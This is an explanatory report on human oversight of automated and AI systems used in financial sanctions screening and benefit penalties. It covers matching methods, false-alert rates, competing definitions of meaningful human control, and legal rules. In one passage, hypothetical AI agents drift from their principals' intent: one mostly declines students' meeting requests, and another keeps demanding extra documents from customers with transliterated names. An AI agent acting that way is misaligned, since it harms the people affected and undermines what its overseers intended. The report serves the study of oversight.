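# Meaningful human control over AI systems used in sanction enforcement: what it requires and how to verify it

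## How AI systems are used to enforce sanctions

A sanction is a restriction or penalty that a public authority imposes itself or obliges others to impose. Governments use sanctions to shut terrorists, drug traffickers and hostile regimes out of the financial system. Far more routinely, they also use them against people who claim benefits they are not entitled to or fail to declare income. Automated systems now do much of the searching in both settings. They match names against lists, score people for risk, and propose or trigger the resulting measure. Law and policy often require that a person keep meaningful control of such decisions, which means a real influence on the outcome and not only a formal one. Whether anyone has such control depends a good deal on how the system works and when a person becomes involved.

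### Two families of sanction

Financial sanctions work largely through lists. In the United States, the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) keeps the Specially Designated Nationals List, which holds thousands of names. According to OFAC's *Introduction to the Office of Foreign Assets Control* (2026), people and companies under US jurisdiction generally may not deal with anyone on that list (a designated person) and must block any property they hold that belongs to that person. Blocked money still belongs to its owner, who cannot withdraw or transfer it. The UK, the European Union and the UN Security Council have their own sanctions. The state picks the targets, and private firms, mostly banks, have to find them among their customers and apply the sanctions.

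An administrative penalty is a fine, a benefit cut or a debt that a public body imposes under its own rules. The body has no existing list of offenders, so it searches its records for signs of fraud or non-compliance. The reviewer, the person who decides the case, then has to judge conduct, such as whether a benefit claimant hid earnings. The answer may depend on payslips, the claimant's explanation and how the reviewer interprets the rules. A bank's reviewer, by contrast, usually has to establish whether a customer is the person on a sanctions list, which a passport will often settle.

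Comparing names against a sanctions list will not identify every blocked company. OFAC also treats a company as blocked if blocked persons together own half or more of it, even when the company appears on no list.

### The path of a case

Cases of both kinds go through much the same stages: data, match or score, alert, review, measure, notice and appeal. One example is a bank customer who shares a first name and surname with a designated person. Another is a benefit claimant who declared lower earnings than her employer reported. The second example is a simplified composite because procedures differ between public bodies.

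The bank's software uses the name, date of birth, address and passport number that the customer gave when opening the account, and the list entries that OFAC's staff wrote. In a 2026 press release, *Treasury Announces Second Round of Sanctions Removals, Updates in Modernization Initiative*, the U.S. Treasury acknowledged that older entries sometimes lack identifying details that are now routine. In that round, OFAC removed 84 people and entities and improved the details in 22 entries. Where an entry holds little beyond a name, a reviewer has little to check the customer against. For the claimant, the software links her declaration to her employer's pay reports, and officials chose those records long before her case arose.

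The software then calculates how closely the customer's details resemble each list entry. For the claimant, it calculates the gap between the two earnings figures or estimates more broadly how likely her claim is to be wrong. People's main role at this stage is to set, in advance and for everybody, the threshold above which a result counts. OFAC declined to recommend a threshold on the help page for its *Sanctions List Search Tool*, a free public search engine, and left each user to choose one.

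A result above the threshold becomes an alert, a notice that the case may call for a sanction. The software may hold the customer's payment while the alert waits in a queue, and it puts the claimant's file on a list for checking. Nobody has looked at either case yet, and nobody will look at cases below the threshold. Banks can also suppress alerts by rule. Once staff have cleared a customer, they may add him to a "false hit list". According to OFAC guidance, the software then typically raises no further alerts about him, so the earlier decision also covers his later payments, which are neither held nor manually reviewed.

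Software may flag transactions that have nothing to do with a sanctions target, and at that point "human intervention becomes critical", according to OFAC's *I just received an interdiction "alert." What do I do?* (2015). Under advice that OFAC updated in September 2026 on how to tell a valid match, the reviewer first finds out which list the alert refers to, because screening products also search lists that other agencies, software vendors and the bank itself maintain. The reviewer then opens the full entry, compares its aliases, date and place of birth, nationality, passport number and address with the customer's, and asks for a birth certificate or driver's licence if the file has too little information. A match on the surname alone or a different date of birth suggests a false alert, while several matching details with nothing to disqualify them suggest a true one.

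If the reviewer can reasonably rule the match out, the payment may go ahead. OFAC asks the bank to record each step and the information behind the conclusion. OFAC also says it does not confirm matches or false positives, so the bank's reviewer now has to make that judgement. Its 2015 answer had advised banks to talk to OFAC before blocking on anything less than an exact match.

The official who opens the claimant's file has to find out why the figures differ. The employer may have reported a payment in the wrong month, or the software may have joined the records of two people with similar names. The file alone may not show the cause, so the official may have to ask the claimant.

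When a match is true, the bank still has to work out which measure applies. It blocks a designated person's property and moves any money to a separate interest-bearing account. It rejects a prohibited payment in which no blocked person has an interest, and it may process a payment that a licence or exemption allows. In a benefits case, an official, or software acting on the official's approval, cuts the claimant's benefit or records a debt.

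The bank must report a block or a rejection to OFAC within ten business days, and must file a yearly report on any property that remains blocked. These reports don't go to the customer, who may first learn of the problem when a payment fails. The claimant, by contrast, gets a letter, which software may have filled in from a template.

People do nearly all the work on appeal, and much of it falls to the person under sanction. Our customer is not on the list, so it makes no sense for him to petition for removal. OFAC suggests that he show the bank a screenshot of the search result and government identification. If the bank has already frozen his account, he must apply to OFAC for a licence to release his money, and OFAC warns of delays when it has many requests. People who are on the list can petition for removal, and since June 2026 they have been able to do so through an online portal. The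 claimant asks the public body to reconsider and, if that fails, goes to a tribunal or a court.

### Rules, fuzzy matching, scores and agents

Four kinds of software do the matching, scoring and sorting, often in combination, and each gives the reviewer something different to check. The simplest applies a fixed rule written by a person, such as one that flags every payment to a certain country or every claim in which declared and reported earnings differ by more than a set amount. The reviewer can read the rule and see why it produced the alert.

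Fuzzy name matching allows for variations in spelling. One standard measure, the edit distance, counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one string of characters into another. Dividing that count by the length of the longer string and subtracting the result from one gives a similarity score, which software usually expresses on a scale from 0 to 100. Turning "Mohamed" into "Muhammad" takes three edits, and the longer spelling has eight letters, so the score is 100 × (1 − 3/8) = 62.5.

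*Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?* (Allen and Hatfield, 2025), by two economists at the US Federal Reserve Board, gives "NPC International" and "NVC International" as an example of different organisations with similar names. The names differ by one character in seventeen, which gives a similarity score of 94. At a threshold of 80, which the economists consider realistic, this measure alone would flag the wrong company and fail to match the two spellings of one man's name. Banks can combine several measures, some of which give extra weight to the opening letters or sort the words alphabetically before comparing them, but a higher threshold still means fewer false alerts and more missed matches.

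A machine-learned score comes from a statistical model that developers fit to past cases, without writing each criterion themselves. The model gives weight to the features of a payment or claim that were associated with fraud or error in those cases, and the reviewer may see only a number. The U.S. Treasury's *Report to Congress from the Secretary of the Treasury on Innovative Technologies* (2026) warns that AI models can operate as a "black box", which makes it hard for compliance staff to justify a decision to a regulator or customer. It adds that past transaction data may carry the biases of past enforcement.

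One use of language models, the technology behind chatbots, is to compare names. Allen and Hatfield gave models from four developers 2,756 pairs of organisation names or street addresses and asked for a similarity score. Averaged over score thresholds from 80 to 95, the larger models produced 92% fewer false positives than the best fuzzy matching method and found 11% more of the true matches.

The result is impressive, but the test conditions favored the models. Another language model had written the near-matches, the data came from ten countries such as Canada, France and Australia, and Allen and Hatfield left out the names of individuals because the lists contain so many phonetic transliterations. The test did not include Russian, Arabic, Chinese or Farsi, the most common languages of origin on OFAC's lists. Stronger models have appeared since, but the test does not show whether they would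 do as well on personal names in live screening.

The language models were slow, taking almost half a second per comparison, over ten thousand times as long as fuzzy matching. Allen and Hatfield therefore proposed a cascade that uses fuzzy matching for pairs with very high or very low scores and a language model for the uncertain pairs in between. A human reviewer's judgement would otherwise matter most for these uncertain pairs.

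The other job is done by an agent, a program built on a language model that gathers the material on an alert and writes a recommendation. A reviewer checking a fuzzy match has two records to compare, but when an agent has written up the case, it has already made the comparison and reached a conclusion, so the reviewer has to decide how much of that work to redo.

### Current use

Banks use all of these to some degree. The U.S. Treasury reported in March 2026 that financial institutions use AI to watch for fraud and suspicious activity, to assign customers risk scores that change with their transactions and, in some cases, to reduce false alerts. Institutions were experimenting with generative tools that help staff complete case reviews and draft the narratives of suspicious activity reports. Compliance staff had also used language models to automate sanctions screening checks. The department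 drew on its own research and on more than 220 public comments, many from industry associations and technology companies. It did not count how many banks do any of this, so its report is good evidence that the practices exist but weak evidence of how common they are.

The U.S. government also uses such tools. *U.S. Department of the Treasury's AI Strategy for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (Malik, 2025) lists models that help identify suspicious patterns, including sanctions evasion, in large volumes of transaction data. OFAC is also replacing its case management system. The U.S. Treasury's *Congressional Budget Justification and Annual Performance Plan and Report FY 2027* requests $3.7 million towards a successor that would support "AI-enabled workflows". One reason it gives is that the yearly rate of new sanctions has risen more than 1,000% since September 2001.

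The UK has a public register of algorithmic tools, including some relevant to administrative penalties. Since 2024 central government departments have had to publish details of tools that significantly influence decisions with public effect. The register had more than 100 entries in November 2025, according to *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment by the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator. They include tools for detecting welfare fraud, for scoring the risk of claims to Universal Credit (the main working-age benefit), for child maintenance compliance and for choosing tax investigations. The benefits department expects its tools against Universal Credit fraud to save £1.6 billion by 2030–31.

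The register makes the extent of automated decision-making here look clearer than it is. The ICO observes that many organisations describe their systems as "decision support" because a person stays involved. In a government survey, 84% of organisations that had adopted AI said they check its outputs, and 67% reported significant checking. These are the organisations' own accounts, and they don't specify what the checking involves.

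### Why most alerts are false

If a bank has 1,000,000 customers, of whom 50 are designated persons, and its software flags 98% of the designated persons and 1% of everyone else, it will flag 49 designated persons and about 10,000 other customers.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designated | 49 | 1 | 50 |
| Not designated | about 10,000 | about 989,950 | 999,950 |

A false positive is an alert about someone who is not designated, and a false negative is a designated person who triggers no alert. If *N* is the number of customers, *D* the number of designated persons, *s* the share of them that the software flags and *f* the share of everyone else that it flags, the proportion of alerts that are true is *sD* / (*sD* + *f*(*N* − *D*)). Here that is 49 out of roughly 10,049, or one in 205. The software does not flag the fiftieth designated person, so no reviewer sees that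 case. A reviewer who handles fifty alerts a day would see a true match about once every four working days.

A supervisor who judges reviewers by accuracy alone can rank a careless one above a conscientious one. If 49 of 10,049 alerts correctly identify designated persons, a reviewer who clears every alert unread is right 99.5% of the time but lets all 49 people through. A conscientious reviewer who confirms 44 of the 49, and wrongly confirms 50 of the other 10,000 alerts, is right slightly less often, at 99.45%.

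Better matching reduces the problem but does not remove it. If the bank cut its false alerts by 92%, the figure from Allen and Hatfield's test, about 800 would remain alongside the 49 true ones, and a reviewer who cleared every alert would still be right 94% of the time.

With administrative penalties, most alerts may instead be correct. If 5% of a million benefit claims contain a real breach and the software has the same detection and false-alarm rates, it flags 49,000 claims correctly and 9,500 wrongly. The easiest thing for an idle official to do is then to approve every alert, which is right 84% of the time but penalises 9,500 people who did nothing wrong.

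### Who pays for an error

A bank that misses a match breaks the law, in many cases even if it had no reason to know. OFAC can impose civil penalties on this strict standard, up to $377,700 for each violation of the main sanctions statute as of January 2025, though it treats a sound compliance programme as a mitigating factor. The UK also penalises misses. BCLP's *New OFSI Decision gives best guidance yet on sanctions due diligence* (2026) discusses the case of Bank of Scotland, which had to pay £160,000 after its screening failed on a spelling variant of a designated customer's name. For the bank, a false match only takes some staff time and may lose a customer's goodwill, so banks have good reason to set thresholds low and accept many false alerts. But the customer loses the use of the money and has to prove who he is, so this is tolerable only if somebody checks the alerts properly.

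*TransUnion v. Ramirez*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 2021, concerned an addition to credit reports that compared consumers' names with OFAC's list. TransUnion, one of the three large American credit-reporting companies, used no other information to narrow down the matches, according to ABA Journal's *Thomas, liberal justices dissent in SCOTUS standing decision*, so even a plainly different date of birth would not have stopped an alert. In 2011, Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car on credit in Dublin, California. The dealership refused and told him that he was on the government's "terrorist list", according to Los Angeles Times' *Supreme Court rules no right to sue for some wrongly labeled* (2021). His name was similar but not identical to a listed name.

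Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people with such alerts in their files. A jury awarded them more than $60 million, which an appeals court reduced to $40 million. The Supreme Court then ruled, five to four, that only the 1,853 people whose reports TransUnion had sent to businesses had suffered the concrete harm required to sue in federal court. The false alerts about the other 6,332 were in TransUnion's internal files. Howe's *Court limits standing in credit-reporting lawsuit* explains that the majority did not consider an inaccurate internal record a concrete harm by itself, so these people could not recover damages in federal court for the company's failure to check. Justice Clarence Thomas, joined in dissent by the court's three liberals, wrote that TransUnion's misconduct was "exactly the sort of thing that has long merited legal redress". He thought it was common sense that a letter calling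 someone a potential terrorist does harm.

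## Competing definitions of meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons. It first appeared in *Killer Robots* (2013), a policy paper by the British campaign group Article 36 that criticised the UK's military doctrine on unmanned aircraft. The group accepted that a person always sets the parameters of a mission, but thought this far too little. It wanted control over each individual attack, which required an operator with adequate information about the target and its surroundings, a positive action by that operator to start the attack, and people who answer for the outcome. In a later briefing, Article 36 (2015) added that control must amount to more than pressing a button on a computer's instruction. By then the phrase had become a major theme of UN talks on weapons, often without the words "over individual attacks". UNIDIR,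 the UN's institute for disarmament research, noted that the phrase could then mean control over a weapon system, its critical functions or single attacks.

Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, feared that without a clear definition the phrase would become an "empty platitude". They proposed that operators must make informed, conscious decisions, know enough to judge whether an attack is lawful, and have proper training and a tested weapon. Operators need not see the target themselves. In their view, a fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range has meaningful control despite relying entirely on sensors and computers. An official who reads a benefit claimant's file is in a similar position, since computers assembled most of what she sees. Researchers have since applied the idea to self-driving cars, medical diagnosis, content moderation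 and hiring, often to prevent a "responsibility gap", in which a system does harm and nobody is responsible. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, still found no universally accepted definition.

Definitions of meaningful human control fall into four kinds, depending on whether control is defined as a property of the whole system, the reviewer, the organisation's arrangements, or the link between a judgement and its outcome.

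### Responsiveness to reasons

The most elaborate definition, in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018), is based on a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On that theory, people are responsible for an action if the mechanism that produced it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone acting out of a phobia fails the first test, because even strong reasons would not have changed what he did. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven focused less on the individual reviewer than on the software and the people around it, which they treated as one decision-making mechanism, and derived two necessary conditions for control.

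The tracking condition is that the system responds, demonstrably and verifiably, to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances. They borrowed the logic from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, which asks what would happen if the facts were different. For a claimant suspected of hiding earnings, it comes to a pair of conditionals:

- If she had hidden earnings, the system would penalise her.
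- If she had not hidden earnings, the system would not penalise her.

Both must hold across a wide range of circumstances, though Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow a reasonable threshold for systems that work with probabilities. High accuracy on familiar cases is not enough. They cite an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by relying on snow in the background, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. Similarly, a fraud model could be right about most claims because past fraud clustered in certain postcodes, and then flag an honest claimant who moved to one of them. The system's behaviour must also change when the reasons change. If the legislature stopped penalising late reports, the system should stop penalising them too.

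The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be able to see that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects. The condition can go unmet even when everyone acts in good faith. For example, programmers may know the limits of their software but assume that managers are responsible for its use, while the managers accept the responsibility but overestimate the software.

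Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, translated the two conditions into four properties that designers can work towards:

1. The system has an explicit "moral operational design domain", a statement of the situations in which it may operate that covers what it ought to do as well as what it can do. Its software stays within those limits.
2. People and software have compatible representations of the task and of each other's limits. In a benefits office, this would include what counts as undeclared income.
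3. People have the ability and authority that their responsibility calls for. Responsibility should not exceed authority, and authority should not exceed ability.
4. Explicit links connect what the software does to human decisions. Whoever makes a morally significant decision knows at the time that they are responsible for it, and from any consequence an investigator can readily find the decisions that led to it.

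If a bank wrongly freezes an account, an investigator applying the last property might look beyond the clerk who confirmed the match to the manager who set the matching threshold. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues admit that this property requires more than the original tracing condition. They developed the properties through structured brainstorming across several disciplines and illustrated them with two imagined cases, an automated car and a hiring system. The properties are sensible design aims, but the exercise did not test whether systems with them make better decisions.

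### The reviewer's abilities and motives

A claimant might reasonably care less about the whole system than about the official who has her file. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, define control at that level. They treat "meaningful" and "effective" oversight as the same thing and take its main purpose to be reducing risk. The person in charge of oversight is effective if and only if she has all of the following:

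- **Causal power:** she can make a sufficient causal difference to the relevant part of the world, such as whether a penalty takes effect.
- **Epistemic access:** she knows enough about her decision situation, including what she can do and what would follow.
- **Self-control:** she can decide on any of the courses of action open to her and carry it out.
- **Fitting intentions:** she wants to do what her role requires.

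"On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight" defines effective oversight with the formula "Effectiveness = Moral Responsibility + Fitting Intentions", where moral responsibility consists of causal power, epistemic access and self-control. A clerk who knows that a freeze is wrong and could lift it, but doesn't care enough to do so, is morally responsible for the freeze but is not an effective overseer, because the clerk lacks fitting intentions.

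These conditions are all matters of degree. Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave "sufficient" and "fitting" vague, because a factory robot and a university admissions tool call for different powers and knowledge. This makes their definition more useful for diagnosing problems with oversight than as a standard for inspectors. A reviewer with a few seconds per case may lack epistemic access, and one whose work is so dull that her mind inevitably wanders lacks self-control. An official who must both meet a savings target and protect claimants from error has conflicting intentions. Accountability can also backfire, since a reviewer who has to file a report whenever she overrides the software may let a wrong recommendation stand. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) builds on these conditions with principles from the study of work. It suggests that a motivating, satisfying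 job makes fitting intentions more likely, though no interface can guarantee them.

### Conditions that an organisation can put in place

Under a procedural definition, control exists if the organisation has given the reviewer authority to refuse, adequate information, enough time and suitable training. The lists from the weapons debate are early versions of this definition, and some legal rules on automated decisions use similar terms. The definition is attractive because an inspector can apply it by checking software permissions, staff rosters and training records, without judging what a reviewer is thinking.

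But a reviewer may have all these conditions in place and make no use of them. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues give the example of a manager who has the final say on hiring but merely signs off the software's recommendations. A related difficulty came up in the debate over autonomous weapons, where Roorda argued that a weapon stays under sufficient control, even with no operator involved at the moment of attack, if commanders have followed established targeting procedures such as NATO's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven replied that a commander would have to assess the weapon's accuracy, its resistance to tampering and likely battlefield conditions, among other things, and that an official duty to do so does not make anyone capable of it. Procedures are best seen as preconditions. Their absence is good evidence that control is missing, but having them in place shows only that a reviewer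 had the opportunity to exercise control.

### A difference to the outcome

Under the counterfactual definition, a reviewer has control over a case if the opposite judgement would have changed the outcome, given the same recommendation from the AI system. Formally, if *R* is the recommendation, *J* the reviewer's judgement and *O*(*R*, *J*) the resulting outcome, the reviewer has control when *O*(*R*, *J*) ≠ *O*(*R*, *J*′), where *J*′ is the opposite judgement.

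Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, analyse human involvement in causal terms. They compare a person whose contribution the process requires to a gate. An official who must sign before any penalty takes effect is a gate, however routine her signature has become, and is causally necessary for every penalty. Baum and Laux do not conclude that she oversees anything. She may sign without reading, in which case she is still causally necessary but exercises no real judgement.

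An official can have control in the counterfactual sense even if the software caused her decision. *When is using AI the rational choice?* (2025) defines an AI system as having caused a decision if the user would have decided differently without it. In one of its examples, a clinician using AI image reading misses a cancer they would have found unaided. Suppose an official is inclined to let a claimant off but changes her mind when she sees a high risk score. The score caused her decision, but she still had control because a refusal would have stopped the penalty.

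### Three reviewers

Whether a particular person has meaningful control can depend on which definition is used. In a hypothetical benefits office, software recommends for or against a penalty, and three reviewers handle similar cases. The agreeing reviewer studies every file and always agrees with the software, which is accurate. The random reviewer rejects 10% of recommendations, chosen by a random number generator. The blocked reviewer studies her files and judges them well, but her screen has no option to reject a recommendation.

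| Definition | Agreeing reviewer | Random reviewer | Blocked reviewer | What would count as proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons-based | Control | Tracking suffers; tracing may hold | Control possible, but through other people | Outcomes change when relevant facts change, and someone understands the system and accepts responsibility |
| Reviewer-based | Control | No control | No control | The reviewer's actual powers, knowledge, attention and motives |
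| Procedural | Control | Control | No control | Permissions, case files, time allowed and training records |
| Counterfactual | Control | Control | No control | A different judgement produces a different outcome |

All four definitions credit the reviewer who agrees with the system with control, but the record of decisions is not enough to confirm it, because a colleague who approved the same cases unread would leave the same record. Sterz and colleagues note that automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's output despite available evidence that it is wrong, is especially likely when a system is reliable, because it then becomes rational to attend to other things. To distinguish the two reviewers, a tester would need to know what each would do with a wrong recommendation. The tester should not require the agreeing reviewer to have changed some outcomes, since that would disqualify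 every competent reviewer if the software were perfect.

The random reviewer looks independent if we only count refusals. He has the authority, files, time and training, and his choices change one outcome in ten. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong and that a refusal reverses the outcome. On average, he will reject 5 of the wrong recommendations and 95 of the correct ones, leaving 140 wrong outcomes, compared with 50 if every recommendation were followed. A defender of the counterfactual definition could fairly reply that drawing a random number is not judging, but that reply needs some account of what judging involves, which the causal test alone does not provide.

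The two conditions of the reasons-based definition, tracing and tracking, can give different results for a reviewer who reverses decisions at random. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven observe that people who knowingly settle an important matter by tossing a coin remain accountable for the result, so the outcomes may be traceable to this reviewer. Tracking requires outcomes to respond to the relevant reasons, and his reversals respond to nothing in the file. But because tracking is a property of the whole system and admits a threshold, an office that employs him might still meet the definition if its software were good enough. Under the definition of Sterz and colleagues, he fails outright because he does not intend to do his job, and if he leaves the files unread, he also lacks epistemic access.

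The definitions disagree about whether the blocked reviewer's lack of power matters. Sterz and colleagues would say that she has only "pseudo-options", like someone with a stop button that does not work. Liu and Xu likewise hold that a design fundamentally undermines control if it prevents human decisions from taking effect. Yet the system can meet both the tracking and tracing conditions without her if the software responds to the right facts and its designers understand it and accept responsibility. Under a procedural definition, the verdict depends on what the inspector checks, because her job description may include the power to refuse even though her screen gives her no way to do so.

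Of the four definitions, the reviewer-based one gives the most plausible results for all three people, but it requires the most private evidence. The counterfactual test is much easier to run and reliably identifies the blocked reviewer, but it misses the random one.

### Control with nobody present

If tracking and tracing do not require the blocked reviewer, an agency might conclude that they require no reviewers at all. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that control does not require a person close to the decision in space or time. The relevant reasons may be those of designers, programmers, legislators or policy-makers. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) adapts the account to scientific research and also takes it to require only that some of the people involved meet the conditions. Peter Asaro and other critics of autonomous weapons had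 insisted that a person must decide on each attack near the time it happens. Someone facing a benefit cut might make the same demand, and might feel that a definition a fully automatic system can satisfy leaves out the "human" in human control.

One reply is that a person's presence alone achieves very little, because someone in the loop may merely push a button by reflex when a light goes on. A better reply is that tracking requires the system to respond to the facts that matter. Suppose the claimant's employer reported a payment in the wrong month and only she can explain the discrepancy. Software that compares two databases does not respond to the fact that matters here, however accurate it is on average. To track that fact, the agency needs a way to hear her explanation and act on it, which in practice usually means an official. The case for a person is weaker when a bank's alert depends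 on a passport number already in the file.

An agency could also restrict automatic penalties to cases that its records settle. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven similarly suggest separate lanes for self-driving cars that cannot safely deal with cyclists. None of these improvements in tracking will satisfy people who think it wrong in principle for a machine to decide penalties, as some opponents of autonomous weapons think it wrong for a machine to decide who lives or dies.

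### Blame without power

A different weakness of tracing is that an organisation that has to name a responsible person may name whoever is nearest. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) studies several well-known accidents involving automated systems, along with their media coverage, and describes how responsibility can fall on a person who had limited control over the system's behaviour. Elish calls such a person a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technological system because the human operator takes the blame, according to a summary by EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnography.

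The blocked reviewer is an obvious candidate for blame because her name is in the log beside every penalty. Anyone who traces a wrongful penalty will reach her first, and the office can truthfully report that a trained official confirmed it.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reply that tracing, besides identifying someone to blame, requires people along the chain who are able and motivated to prevent bad outcomes. In their example of aircraft collision-avoidance systems, pilots should check beforehand whether the cockpit will let them do what they ought to do. If a pilot neglects the check and is later unable to act as he should, he is responsible because of that earlier failure. If he did what he could and reasonably relied on engineers and inspectors who let him down, they are responsible. By the same reasoning, the blocked reviewer should report the missing option once she notices it,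 and the people who commissioned the screen are responsible for what happens after that. Designers must make such checks feasible.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues close more of the gap by requiring that responsibility never exceed authority. Under that rule, naming the blocked reviewer would show that the system had failed the test. The original tracing condition is easier to abuse because it requires only that there be at least one suitable person somewhere in the chain.

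Some evidence suggests that powerlessness also changes how overseers see themselves. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports a drone-crash experiment in which participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash, than participants who had a choice. These are participants' own perceptions, so they don't show whom an employer or a court would blame. They do suggest that if an office removes a reviewer's options, it can't expect her to keep feeling responsible. This matters because tracing depends on somebody recognising that responsibility.

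### Whose reasons count

It matters whose reasons the tracking condition refers to, because a system that tracks one set of reasons may fail to respond to others. A benefits official may want to clear a backlog. The legislature may have wanted to penalise people who conceal income, not people whose employers make mistakes. The claimant has her own reasons, such as rent due on Friday.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require only that the reasons be human and relevant, and they acknowledge that people will disagree about which ones are. They also accept that a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack may have meaningful control over it, because the weapon does what he wants and he understands what it does. By analogy, an agency that knowingly used unreliable software to raise unfounded debts would have meaningful control over that software. This definition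 rightly prevents the agency from blaming the program, but it gives claimants no protection.

Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, tried to resolve an ambiguity in the account. According to Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, he argues that the system must track normative reasons, which count for or against an action whether or not anyone cares about them, rather than the considerations that motivate someone. This rules out the official's wish to clear the backlog as a justification for penalties. But it creates another problem, which Veluwenkamp also raises, because some normative reasons apply to everyone. If everyone has a reason to avoid penalising the innocent, we cannot tell whose system it is or who answers for it from the fact that it tracks that reason.

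Baum and colleagues respond that people acquire particular reasons through their roles. A supervisor has a commitment to her students, and a member of an institution is bound by its rules on confidentiality. They concede that this limits the account to cases where someone occupies a suitable role. The account fits a benefits official fairly well, because her office gives her a duty to apply the legislature's rules and to hear the claimant. It is harder to apply to a bank's reviewer, because her employer wants to avoid penalties for missed matches, the state wants designated persons found, and the customer wants access to his money. Her role alone does not determine how much weight to give the customer's interest, so a regulator or legislature would have to decide that.

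### Reworkings for AI agents

Baum and colleagues extended the argument about roles to AI agents that act over many steps without asking permission for each. Approving every step would defeat the purpose of using such an agent, while a review of overall patterns may come after the harm. Their main example is an agent that handles a researcher's correspondence. It has a good local reason for declining each meeting, but over a week it mostly turns down students, whose requests tend to arrive at short notice. The agent responds to "proximal" reasons, such as a full diary, and misses "distal" ones, such as the researcher's commitment to supervising students.

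One proposal is a "normative agenda", which the person delegating the work writes before the agent starts. It sets out the purposes of the work, what the agent may and may not do, the wider considerations it should weigh, and when it must hand a matter back to a human. The person then inspects what the agent did and revises the agenda. A bank might let an agent close alerts where the passport numbers differ, forbid it to freeze anything, and require it to pass on any case in which a customer disputes the match. Inspection might show that the agent keeps demanding extra documents from customers whose names have many transliterations, even though each request looked reasonable on its own.

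Responsibility under this scheme is "strict moral answerability". The person who set the agenda must explain what the agent does even if she was not at fault, because she could have taken precautions earlier. This puts the burden on someone higher up than the person in the crumple zone, provided that whoever signs the agenda also has the power to change it.

Writing the rules in advance gives a person a different kind of control from deciding a case. Baum and Laux point out that neither advance constraints nor later audits can make someone causally necessary for an individual decision, because both act on the process. So a claimant whose benefit is cut by an agent has had no reviewer in the counterfactual sense, even if the agenda is excellent. The correspondence example also makes delegation look easier than it is in enforcement, because the researcher bears much of the harm from her agent's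 mistakes, while in sanction enforcement the harm falls mainly on someone else. Baum and colleagues want the agenda to be open to challenge and the inspection to include the views of those affected, but this helps future claimants more than the one whose benefit has already been cut.

Liu and Xu take a more conventional approach and grade human involvement by risk. AI may decide routine, low-risk matters alone. At moderate risk, people must supervise its proposals, and at high risk it may only support a human who decides. A benefit cut or frozen account seems to belong in the top tier, since Liu and Xu also want people to make the final decision on crucial matters of social justice. The scheme requires a human decision in each serious case but does not by itself ensure that the person forms a view of the case, so control still depends on the reviewer.

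### Independent judgement

From here on, a reviewer exercises independent judgement if her decision responds to the facts of the case and can depart from the software's recommendation. Responding to the facts means that changing a relevant fact can change her decision even if the recommendation stays the same. For example, if a payslip in the file were changed to show that the claimant had declared everything, but the software still recommended a penalty, an independent reviewer would refuse it. The recommendation must be held fixed because the decisions of someone who approves everything unread also change with the facts, but only when the recommendation changes too.

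A reviewer who agrees with the system's recommendation meets this standard if she would have refused it had the file called for refusal. A reviewer who departs from recommendations at random does not meet it, because her decisions do not respond to the facts. A reviewer who responds to the facts but has no power to depart from the recommendation also fails to meet it.

A reviewer can be independent in this sense and still give an accurate system considerable weight, even following it in every case for months if the files support it. How often she rejects its recommendations depends on how often the software is wrong as well as on how she judges, so case records need careful reading.

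Baum and Laux propose a stricter test, which asks whether the person could in principle have reached the same judgement independently, or whether the system partly constitutes what she perceives and how she reasons. In one of their examples, a hospital's warning software has gradually shaped a clinician's idea of a dangerous patient. She can still overrule an alert, but she learned her sense of risk from the system she is checking. The working sense does not exclude her, since experts learn from their tools all the time, but a reviewer like her may miss the same things the software misses.

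Even brief exposure to a system's output can affect a reviewer's judgment. Sterz and colleagues describe how a high risk score acts as an anchor and draws attention to evidence that fits it. They mention two possible remedies: making reviewers think about a case for some time before deciding, and withholding the system's output until they have decided. The second is difficult when an AI agent has prepared the case, because its selection of facts can steer the reviewer before she sees any recommendation. If the write-up of a bank alert omits a conflicting date of birth, even a careful reviewer may confirm a false match for what look like good reasons. She needs the underlying records and time to read them so that her decision responds to the facts of the case.

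## What the law requires of the human reviewer

Under European data protection law, the rules for an automated penalty or account freeze depend on whether a person played a meaningful part in the decision. If nobody did, the decision counts as solely automated, even if an official signed it. EU legislators have since added rules for banks and for high-risk AI systems, and the US government has rules for its own agencies. These rules cover different sanctions and together leave out some of the most serious.

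### Solely automated decisions

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. A benefit cut has a legal effect, and losing access to a bank account will usually be significant enough. The article protects only individuals, so a company cannot rely on it if a bank freezes its account by mistake.

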